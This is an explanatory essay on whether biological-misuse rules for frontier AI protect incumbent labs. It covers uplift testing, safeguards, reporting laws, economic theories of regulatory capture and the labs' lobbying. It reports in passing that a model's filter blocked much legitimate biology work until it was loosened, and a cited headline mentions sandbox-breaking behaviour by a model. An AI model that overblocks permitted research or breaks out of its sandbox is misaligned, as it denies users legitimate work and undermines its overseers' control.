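# Do biological misuse rules for frontier AI protect incumbent labs? The regulatory moat argument and the evidence

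## Background: the duties and the moat argument

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what developers can currently build. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on very large amounts of text, images and code, and one model can answer questions, write software or help with laboratory research. Few firms can afford to make one. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that it costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that five to ten American firms are doing it.

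A model that is good enough at biology and chemistry to help researchers might also help someone make a weapon. Developers test for this risk before release, and governments have begun to write rules about the testing, the precautions and the publication of results. Critics say these rules protect the leading companies, because companies with billions in revenue can pay for specialists and lawyers that startups can't afford. They call this a regulatory moat, a lasting advantage that established firms gain because a rule costs new competitors relatively more.

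### What uplift means

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for risks the company should prepare for: they should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts biological and chemical capabilities among the few that meet all five, along with cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

The "net new" criterion concerns uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it. A model that recites a textbook gives very little uplift, since the person could have opened the textbook. A high score on a biology exam therefore doesn't settle whether a model gives much uplift, and testers also need to estimate how well the same person would have done with a search engine and a library. Google DeepMind looks for scenarios in which a model would give an attacker meaningful uplift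 towards severe harm. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* (FSF stands for Frontier Safety Framework, the company's own rulebook) describes the resulting estimates of harm as highly uncertain, because there is so little historical data.

An exercise that Anthropic ran on its Claude Mythos 5.2 model, released in November 2026, shows the kind of results testers get. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes them in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of 16 participants who worked on a problem about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders guessed that reproducing the work unaided would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. Yet no report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Participants and graders were also estimating what would have happened without the model, which is weaker evidence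 than a randomized trial, where chance decides who gets the model. Researchers have run one such trial with novices in a laboratory.

Developers use results like these to rate their own models, on scales that don't match one another. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave uplift at the level it called ASL-3, so it released the model with the safeguards for that level, according to its *System card* (2025). By September 2026 the company was using new labels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the model at CB-1, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which it would stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. It reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2, and thezvi agreed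 but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed the verdict. Google said of Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September 2026, that it "cannot rule out" the model approaching the first uplift threshold for biological information, in a passage reproduced in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. OpenAI has two levels, High for a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for one that could open new ones.

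### Four duties, and one model that meets them all

A biological misuse rule can require a developer to evaluate its model, put safeguards on it, report, and obtain approval before release. Few rules include all four requirements, but suppose an imaginary company, Heron, has trained one large model and wants to sell access to it in a country whose law does.

Heron's staff begin with the duty to evaluate. They put sets of biology questions to the model, compare its answers with those of human experts and go on to longer tasks. They pay outside specialists to try to draw dangerous help out of it, which the field calls red-teaming, and they run an uplift study with volunteers. Practice among real developers varies a great deal here. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what companies had published. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability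 Evaluations* (2025) credits Anthropic with more than ten biological and chemical evaluations of Claude Opus 4 and lists none for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. (That is a count of published tests, and a company may run tests it doesn't publish.)

Heron's results come back unclear, as they often do, and the company cannot rule out that its model would help a beginner, so the duty to safeguard applies. Heron trains the model to refuse certain requests, adds a classifier (a filter that reads requests and answers and blocks some of them), and checks the identity of customers who want to do serious biology. Anthropic already sells its top model roughly this way. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the public version, Claude Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them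 to an older model, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, the same model with looser filters.

Filters also block customers' harmless work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on an earlier version, Fable 5, by about 85% because the filter was stopping too much of this work. Areas such as virology and toxicology stayed off limits. Heron may lose any biologist it wrongly blocks to a rival.

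The next duty is to report. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is an example, and Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* sets out its terms. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it finds and reduces catastrophic risks, and review it every year. Before each release, it must publish a report on the model that includes the results of its risk assessments. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, or within twenty-four hours if the public is in imminent danger. A violation can bring a fine of up to a million dollars. SB 53 is mainly a transparency rule, so a developer must publish and report but doesn't need permission to release a model.

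Heron's country also has a pre-approval rule, so Heron sends its results to a public agency and waits for approval. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for something similar in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants qualified third parties to test models for biological and other dangers, and an agency with the power to block or pull a model, modelled on American aircraft inspection. His second proposal, of 30 November 2026, would let the government stop training and internal use as well as release, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary. Google, for example, currently gives the US government early access to its models voluntarily, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026).

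While Heron waits, it pays salaries and earns nothing from its only product, but a large company in the same queue keeps selling last year's model. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects remarks in which David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser and a critic of the plan, calls it a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices and their queues.

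### Fixed costs, open weights and thresholds

Most of Heron's testing bill would be the same whether it had a thousand customers or a hundred million. This makes it a fixed compliance cost, a cost of obeying a rule that doesn't depend on the number of customers. Filtering every request or checking each new biology customer is a variable compliance cost, which grows with use. Fixed costs burden small firms more because they take up a larger share of revenue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full set of evaluations costs 5 million dollars. A firm with revenue of 50 million dollars would spend a tenth of it on the tests, and a firm with revenue of 5 billion would spend a thousandth.

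Now suppose that Heron had planned to release an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download, run and modify its trained parameters (its "weights", the numbers that training produces). Heron could still evaluate the model and report on it. But it couldn't filter requests that never reached its servers, it wouldn't know who the users were, and users could train away the model's refusals. A duty to safeguard that is only expensive for a company selling access may therefore be impossible for an open-weight developer to meet. Much of the anger about these rules comes from supporters of open models. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, a polemic against Anthropic, Wilcox (2026) argues that the company's business depends on closed models and that open ones let startups work without paying "tribute" to a few gatekeepers.

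Lawmakers usually try to spare small developers by setting a threshold below which some or all of the duties don't apply. One common kind is based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model, and is usually set at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Another is based on the developer's annual revenue. SB 53 uses both, with thresholds of 10^26 FLOP for the model and 500 million dollars for the company.

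Compute is a rough proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research has found models above 10^26 FLOP to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. They would rather the law use a measure of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research. Crossing either kind of threshold brings a whole set of duties at once. Economists call such a jump a notch, and Brookings reports that some observers worry developers will try to stay just under the threshold.

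### The moat argument, step by step

The complaint that AI rules protect big companies is about as old as the rules. In November 2023, the first international AI safety summit met in England, and President Biden had just issued an executive order with a 10^26 threshold. That month, *The case for a little AI regulation*, in the technology newsletter Platformer, considered the claim that government rules would benefit only the biggest companies and concluded that not every safety rule amounts to regulatory capture. The moat argument has four premises and a conclusion, and each has a standard reply.

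1. The duties cost a lot. Testing takes scarce specialists, filters need engineers and constant upkeep, and approval takes time. *Reply:* the leading developers already do most of this voluntarily, so a law adds only the difference.
2. The cost is largely fixed, so it weighs most on whoever has the least revenue to spread it over. *Reply:* filtering, customer checks and incident handling grow with use, and the firms with the most users pay the most for them.
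3. Small or open developers bear it. *Reply:* thresholds exempt nearly all of them, and Brookings counts only about five to eight companies under SB 53.
4. They cannot pass the cost on or escape it, since a startup that has to match a giant's prices can't raise its own, and a developer that gives its model away has no price to raise. *Reply:* a startup can stay under the threshold, build its product on somebody else's model, or use tests and filters that others share.
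5. So competition falls: fewer firms try to build advanced models, fewer open models appear, and the incumbents face less pressure on price and quality. *Reply:* the price of training already keeps almost everyone out, so a rule may exclude very few firms that would otherwise have competed.

The four premises have to be true of the same firm at the same time, which is harder to satisfy than it looks. Requiring approval before release might ruin a company of fifty people, but not while the law exempts companies that small. Even with an exemption, the rule could still hold the company back if it can't grow past the threshold, or if investors won't fund it because they expect the added obligations there.

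People who make the moat argument often add a charge of regulatory capture, meaning that the regulated firms shape the rules or the regulator to suit themselves. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as a warning, because the American airline regulator never approved a new trunk carrier (a major airline) in 40 years. Capture and moats often go together, but a company's motives don't determine how a rule affects competition, since selfish lobbying can produce a rule that excludes nobody and lobbying in good faith can produce one that wipes out the company's rivals. A moat, if there is one, also doesn't show that a rule is a bad idea, because the harm to competition has to be weighed against whatever the rule does to prevent an attack.

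Different steps of the argument need different evidence. Economic theory comes first because it explains when a fixed cost keeps a rival out and when it is only a burden (premises 2 and 4, and the conclusion). The record of who lobbied for and against the rules is evidence about capture, but it bears only indirectly on the premises, since companies can misjudge how a law will affect them. Finding out whether small developers bear the cost is mostly a matter of reading the laws and counting the models above each threshold, now and as computing gets cheaper. Evidence on the size of the cost, and how much of it is fixed, comes from official and independent estimates of paperwork, and then from what evaluations and safeguards cost to run. Open-weight developers are the hardest case for premises 3 and 4.

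The conclusion is the hardest part to check because the AI rules are so new. The closest substitutes for direct evidence are other industries with disclosure or approval rules, and companies that make DNA to order and screen their customers' orders. Specialised biological models also bear on premise 3, since they often come from universities and small firms, and a rule meant for large labs may cover them too. Government testing partnerships may give large labs an advantage unrelated to cost, which would also support the conclusion. Public tests and shared safeguards bear on premise 4, because a small developer that can get them cheaply can avoid the cost disadvantage.

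## How a safety rule can shut out competitors: the economic theory

Economists argued about rules that protect the firms they regulate long before anyone proposed testing language models on virology. Three of their ideas come up often in the dispute over AI, and people tend to conflate them, although they lead to different predictions.

### Why an industry might ask for regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) proposed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", contrary to the common view, then and now, that governments regulate to protect the public. In his account, an industry obtains regulation from politicians in exchange for votes and money. He listed four benefits it may seek: a cash subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitutes (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine) and help with fixing prices.

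Cash subsidies attract newcomers who want a share. This is why, on Stigler's account, American oil refiners preferred import quotas, which kept the gains among existing firms. His most detailed case concerns trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways around 1930. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across the states, weight limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railway hauls were long (so that trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were better. Public-spirited regulation could also explain the result for roads, but the result for railway hauls is much harder to explain that way.

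If AI follows the same pattern, we should expect the leading labs to ask for licensing before subsidies, and to take a close interest in rules on open-weight models, which are substitutes for their products. They should also find lobbying easy, since a handful of firms can share its cost more readily than thousands can. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, adds that fast innovation and knowledge that only the industry has make regulatory capture more likely in AI.

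Stigler also thought that small firms do better in politics than in the market, which limits how far large firms can use regulation against them. This part of his theory gets less attention. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. An exemption for small AI developers therefore roughly fits his theory. His statistical evidence was weak in places. When he tried to explain why some states licensed professions earlier than others, only nine of his 22 coefficients were statistically significant, and he called the results "not robust". According to an anniversary essay in ProMarket, he overclaimed. Sam Peltzman, who extended the theory, later preferred a milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). In this version, a rule can improve health or safety and still favour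 large firms, as with the trials that American regulators require for new drugs.

An industry with political power can also use it to keep the rules weak. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts, who mainly worried that regulatory capture would produce weak regulation or none. So capture doesn't necessarily lead to strict biological rules. Whether a leading lab does better with a strict rule or without one depends on how the rule affects its own costs and its rivals' costs.

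### When it pays to raise everyone's costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models an industry with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. The small firms take the price as given and keep producing until one more unit would cost more than it sells for. The dominant firm sets the price and serves the remaining demand. If something raises the small firms' cost per unit, they produce less, and the dominant firm can charge more or sell more. It gains at once, even if its rivals stay in business, whereas a firm that cuts prices to drive out a rival loses money first and may never recover it.

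The dominant firm comes out ahead if the price it can get for its current output rises by more than its own average cost. Rearranged, the Salop and Scheffman condition gives that price rise as

price rise = (rise in small firms' marginal cost) × (1 − σ)s / [(1 − σ)s + d]

where σ is the dominant firm's market share, s measures how strongly the small firms' output responds to price, and d measures how strongly customers' demand does. Take a market share of 60%, s = 2 and d = 1, all invented. The fraction comes to 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. A rule that adds 9 cents to the small firms' cost of serving a request then lets the dominant firm charge 4 cents more, and it gains if the rule adds less than 4 cents to its own average cost. If customers are quick to walk away (d = 6), the price rises by only about 1 cent.

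Salop and Scheffman note that a mandatory product standard may cost the dominant firm almost nothing. In AI, the equivalent would be a law that requires whatever the leading labs already do. Their theory implies that a lab should favour a biological rule it already meets and resist one that would cost it as much as it would cost its rivals, which is a narrower prediction than Stigler's.

The testing bill for Heron, the imaginary company from the background section, doesn't fit this model well because it doesn't grow with each request. Hviid and Olczak (2015) address that case in *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs* and observe that compliance costs are typically independent of output. A fixed cost doesn't change the price a firm wants to charge, but it does affect whether the firm stays in business, so it can still shut out competitors.

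Suppose three identical firms each earn 9 million dollars a year before fixed costs of 7 million, so each keeps 2 million. If there were only two firms, each would earn 16 million before fixed costs, because they would split the customers two ways and compete less on price. These figures are invented, but they follow a textbook model in which firms choose how much to produce. If a rule adds 2 million to each firm's fixed costs, none of the three makes a profit, and one leaves. The remaining two each keep 16 − 9 = 7 million, 5 million more than before the rule, even after paying the added cost.

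If fixed costs had started at 6 million, the same rule would have raised them to 8 million, and all three firms would have stayed, each earning 2 million less. An added fixed cost excludes only firms whose expected profit was smaller than that cost. For AI, then, much depends on whether a few million dollars would deter any would-be developers.

Hviid and Olczak also show that a less efficient firm can use this strategy to shut out a more efficient one. They warn officials that a company arguing for a rule that seems to hurt it may expect to gain from having fewer competitors. A lab's support for a costly rule is therefore hard to interpret, since it could be sincere or calculated.

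### Bootleggers and Baptists

The third idea is that a rule can draw support both from people who believe in it and from businesses that profit from it. In 1976 Bruce Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected companies to fight expensive rules, but some were afraid he would get rid of the rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains this with the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close. Regulators were content too, since the laws were easy to administer. Yandle thought that regulators prefer simple rules that apply to everyone because they try to keep down their own costs, including the cost of making a mistake.

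Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* put more weight on the details of a rule. Bootleggers backed bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, but they would never have backed a ban on drinking it. Yandle's best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required costly scrubbers (devices that clean exhaust gas) at all new coal-fired power plants, even those that burned clean coal. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States were delighted because clean western coal lost much of its advantage, and most environmental groups also welcomed the requirement. Yandle's warning signs are rules that dictate a technology, grandfather clauses (which exempt whatever already exists) and stricter requirements for newcomers.

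The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the story to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and that companies may share their concerns, but argues that smaller firms face the same costs whatever the motives. If Yandle is right, labs and advocates will agree in public about the danger while the labs concentrate on how the rule is drafted. For a biological rule, one would check whether the law requires a result or a particular method, and whether it covers models already on sale.

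Such a coalition is weak evidence of a moat by itself, though, because almost any law that passes has both idealistic and self-interested supporters. R Street's own remedy is to leave AI safety to competing private bodies, such as insurers and standard-setters, on the ground that developers and users will move to the ones that give trustworthy assurance. That remedy doesn't fit biological misuse well, because most of the victims would never have been customers of the developer.

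### Fixed costs, an exemption and the notch

Suppose each firm must pay the 5-million-dollar evaluation bill from the background section every year and run a filter that uses 1% of its computing. Suppose also that every firm spends 40% of its revenue on computing. These figures are illustrative too.

| Annual revenue | Evaluations (fixed) | Filter (variable) | Total | Total with an exemption below $500 million |
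|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $5 million (10%) | $0.2 million (0.4%) | 10.4% | 0 |
| $500 million | $5 million (1%) | $2 million (0.4%) | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| $50 billion | $5 million (0.01%) | $200 million (0.4%) | 0.41% | 0.41% |

The filter costs every firm the same share of its revenue. At the largest firm, it costs forty times as much as the evaluations, so the cost side of the moat argument depends on how much of the total cost is fixed.

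The exemption cuts the heaviest burden on any firm from 10.4% of revenue to 1.4%, but it also creates a notch, a point where a little more revenue lowers a firm's profit. Suppose a firm keeps 20% of its revenue as profit before the rule. With revenue just under 500 million dollars, it makes almost 100 million. At 500 million it must spend 7 million on tests and filtering, and its profit returns to 100 million only when revenue reaches about 536 million. A company growing by half each year would pass through that range in about two months and hardly notice, but one growing at 3% a year would need more than two years and might prefer to stay below the threshold.

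Firms also find ways round a line. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The “Small Business” Exemption Distortion*, from a group that campaigns against regulation, recalls American scrap dealers who split into two companies, sometimes with a brother in charge of each, as they approached a sales cap. An AI developer could try something similar by putting its model in a separate company, unless the law counted the revenue of affiliates together. (It's one anecdote from a group with a cause, but the incentive is plain enough.)

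Exempting small firms makes economic sense if the benefit of regulating a firm grows with its size. AcaWiki's *Does Size Matter?* summarises an analysis that makes this assumption and treats part of the cost of regulation as fixed, so that regulating very small firms costs more than it's worth. The assumption may fail for biological misuse, because a capable model could help an attacker even if its developer had only fifty customers. Kaplow's *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2019) points out that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of the harm, partly because harmful activity moves to them. It also finds that higher compliance costs don't always justify a higher exemption. A threshold that protects competition may therefore give up some of the safety the rule was meant to provide, and how much depends on how dangerous the exempt models are.

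### What the entrant should expect to pay

An investor deciding whether to fund Heron will consider what the rule might cost later. Suppose Heron has a 10% chance of ever growing large enough to be covered, after which it would owe $5 million a year forever. At a 10% discount rate, those payments would cost 5/0.10 = $50 million in today's money, so a 10% chance of owing them has an expected cost of $5 million. If Heron's training run costs $100 million, the rule adds 5% to that. If the payments would start only after five years, the expected cost drops to about $3 million.

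Without the exemption, Heron would pay from its first year, and the full 50 million would be half the cost of the training run. The exemption reduces the expected cost tenfold in this example. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the claim that compliance costs are fatal to startups that live on venture funding. Heron's bill could plausibly be fatal without the exemption, but with it Heron would not have to pay until it had 500 million dollars in revenue.

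The result depends heavily on the guesses. If compliance cost 50 million a year, the expected cost would be 50 million even with the exemption. If the same odds applied to a developer training a specialised model for 5 million, its expected cost would be as large as its whole training budget. Investors may also doubt that the threshold will stay where it is, since a legislature that can set it at 500 million can later lower it to 50 million. This risk is real but hard to quantify.

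### Costs that never appear on a bill

If Heron needs approval before release, the wait may matter more than the fee. Suppose it spends 10 million dollars a month on staff and idle computers. A three-month review then costs 30 million, six times the expected cost worked out above, and Heron's model becomes more dated during the wait. R Street estimates that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen about 80% since 2023. Stigler cites an older case, in which natural gas sold across state lines, under federal review, cost 5 to 6% more than gas sold within a state because of administrative costs, including delay.

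Deciding case by case gives an agency discretion. Yandle's regulator, who fears making a mistake, has a reason to be slow with an unfamiliar company. If an approved model contributes to an attack, the public will know who approved it, but few people will notice a startup that gave up. R Street argues that large developers also start with an advantage here because they have already paid the fixed costs of organising politically and built up goodwill with lawmakers.

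Established labs also learn things from their earlier submissions that nobody writes down, such as what a convincing uplift study looks like to a reviewer or which objections to expect. This advantage grows if the agency mainly checks paperwork. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a seller of AI systems that controls much of the evidence about its own product. The seller meets the visible documentation requirement but does less to prevent harm than society would want. In the paper's worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the seller does nothing. It falls to 0.37 when customers can't easily switch suppliers and there is no independent auditing, to 0.27 when switching is easy but there is still no independent auditing, and to zero when there is both. The numbers are hypothetical, but easier switching reduces harm in this model and would also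 help new competitors, so safety and competition don't always conflict.

A rule can also effectively ban a way of releasing models. For example, a duty to filter every request effectively bans open-weight release. The argument about fixed costs and revenue doesn't apply to open-weight developers, and a revenue exemption helps them only while they are small.

### Forces that push the other way

A rule that binds only the largest firms raises their costs but not those of smaller firms. In the Salop and Scheffman model, such a rule doesn't raise the price at the dominant firm's current output, so that firm earns less. In the table, the firm with $50 billion in revenue pays $205 million a year and its exempt rival pays nothing. The rival may gain customers as a result, but 0.41% of revenue is too small a cost to make many customers switch.

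Safety rules can also increase demand, and Salop and Scheffman note that consumers can then be better off even at a higher price. A hospital that has never heard of Heron can't judge its biological safeguards and will probably buy from a famous lab. If the law makes Heron pass the same tests as everybody else, the famous lab's name gives it a little less of an advantage. This helps most when a company meets the rule, whether by choice or because it has to, since a startup that relies on an exemption has no test results to show buyers.

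Publication also lets latecomers benefit from other labs' safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes this research as having high upfront costs and substantial spillovers, meaning that much of the benefit goes to firms that didn't pay for it. Economists usually cite spillovers as a reason companies do too little research, but they also help small competitors. If a law makes the first lab publish an evaluation method that it spent 5 million designing, the tenth lab might repeat the evaluation for a fraction of that.

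A safety rule's effect also depends on how strict it is. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides a language model and other firms that adapt it. A safety requirement on the adapted versions can lead the provider to invest more in safety, but an overly strict one may drive the adapting firms away from the language model or push the provider out of the market. The regulator can also subsidise safety work. The economic model assumes perfect enforcement, which no real agency achieves.

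### Conditions for a moat

Theory can't say how large any of these effects is. The Salop and Scheffman result depends on how customers and small firms respond to price, and the Hviid and Olczak result on how close the weakest firm is to leaving, and someone has to measure those things. Theory does supply a list of conditions, and a biological misuse rule becomes a moat only if all of them hold:

1. **Somebody is there to shut out.** At least one developer would enter, or stay, without the rule. If the cost of training has already kept everyone else away, the rule excludes nobody.
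2. **The rule reaches that developer early.** It applies while the developer is small, or investors expect it to apply soon enough to put them off.
3. **Meeting it takes away most of what the developer hoped to earn.** This can happen through fixed costs, a long wait for approval, an unpredictable agency or a duty that its way of releasing models makes impossible. Yandle's warning signs belong here, above all a rule that dictates a method.
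4. **The leaders suffer less than they gain.** They already do what the law requires, or their existing models are exempt, or losing a competitor is worth more to them than compliance costs.
5. **The developer can't buy or copy its way out.** No affordable outside evaluator, published method or shared filter exists.
6. **Customers don't make up the difference.** Passing the tests brings in too little extra business to pay for them.
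7. **The disadvantage lasts.** A burden that disappears after a year of learning isn't a moat. The analysis that AcaWiki summarises found that large firms' advantage in compliance costs persists over time, so this condition may be easier to meet than it sounds.

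## Who has backed and fought these rules

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the first serious attempt at a state law on catastrophic AI risks. Anthropic, the lab most willing to endorse these laws, has also circulated a federal bill that safety advocates consider too weak. This record is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole industry wrote the rules to protect itself, since most large labs should have supported biological misuse rules if they thought the rules would shut out competitors. The critics have a narrower case, though, and most of it concerns Anthropic.

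### The accusation

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security announced a 22-member advisory board on AI safety. Two investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) complained in a Wall Street Journal op-ed that no member came from a startup ("little tech") and that the smallest organisation on the board was worth about a billion dollars. They wrote of AI regulation in general that "the true purpose is to suppress open-source innovation and deter competitive startups". They expected large companies to keep praising open models in public, because the requirements would apply only once an open model became a competitive threat.

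The op-ed cited the board's membership, remarks by industry leaders in favour of strong safeguards, and a comparison with Microsoft, whose executives questioned the security of the free operating system Linux when it threatened Windows. Incumbents can use security fears against an open rival. But the board only gave advice, and the writers had an interest too, since their firm invests in startups.

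In an October 2023 post, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. Meta was giving its models away at the time, so it stood to lose from rules on open models.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the accusation "perplexing" and argued that simple national standards could protect smaller firms, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks isn't a neutral party either. He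 made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*.

The argument resumed in August 2026, when Sacks attacked a proposal by Hassabis for a body modelled on FINRA, the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. This was the plan he called a "DMV for AI". Calling the body self-regulating was a "total fig leaf", he said in remarks that Freedom Bunker (2026) reproduces, because it would report to the government and approve models before release. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, sided mostly with Amodei. He conceded that restaurant chains probably comply with regulations more easily than family restaurants do, but San Francisco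 still has more than 3,000 restaurants. (A restaurant costs far less to open than a frontier lab, so the comparison helps Amodei less than it seems to.)

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wants product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline AI companies. Under liability, a startup could release its model without waiting for permission. But a startup whose model contributed to a biological attack could never pay for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit might not make it careful enough.

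### What the companies did in the states

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and would have made them liable for some disasters. OpenAI wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and that Congress should make such rules. Google and Meta also opposed it, and Meta was especially worried about the liability of developers who release open models. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill too. It had accused large AI companies of wanting regulation, but most of those companies opposed this bill.

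Anthropic asked for amendments to the bill, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Safety advocates found this support half-hearted. *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the company for joining groups that opposed the bill. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported it. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

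Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the liability and shutdown provisions but kept the duties to publish and report. Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back it, according to Fortune (2025). Amodei has defended the company by saying it withheld its support until the bill exempted all but the biggest labs, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. That is some evidence against the moat theory, since a company hoping to burden startups would have had no reason to wait for the exemption.

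Political donations have also gone to both sides. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict state AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke in favour of RAISE when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a narrowed version in December 2025. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) also lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass.

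The companies resisted most when a bill exposed them to lawsuits and least when it mostly required them to publish what they already wrote down. Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts this pattern, but it would also occur if the companies simply wanted to avoid being sued.

### Why positions moved in 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan developed preemption, meaning that federal law overrides state law, far more fully than the testing methods, the thresholds or the bodies that would do the assessing. Eight days after OpenAI's plan, Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block releases. Hassabis's FINRA idea followed in the summer, and *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) notes that Altman,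 Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised it.

Amodei's explanation is that the risks became clear. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form they would take, so a strict law might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. He now thinks the evidence justifies binding rules, and he is glad that other companies have "come around". Cost may also matter, because the leading labs now do much of this testing anyway, and a law requiring it would cost them less than in 2024. Three states had also passed their own laws, which gave every large developer a reason to want a single federal one. That motive fits OpenAI best. Its 2024 letter had already asked for federal rules, so its position changed less than it might appear.

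Anthropic's record became harder to interpret in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that under the draft, outside evaluators would assess models but could certify themselves as qualified. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement. State laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 would no longer apply. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft's "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the preemption language.

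Sacks attacked the same draft as too broad. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley because it applied to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

A bill can be both too weak and too broad, which would burden small firms while adding little safety. But each complaint partly weakens the other. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Such audits would be terrible at catching dangerous models, but they would also be cheap for startups.

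Hashim thinks Anthropic was protecting itself from the government. Ramzanali and Lenhart recount that the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to make the company suspend access to its newest models. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. A company with that fear would want a weak regulator, while one seeking a moat would prefer a strong regulator that made entry difficult.

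### Reactions to the second "pacing" essay

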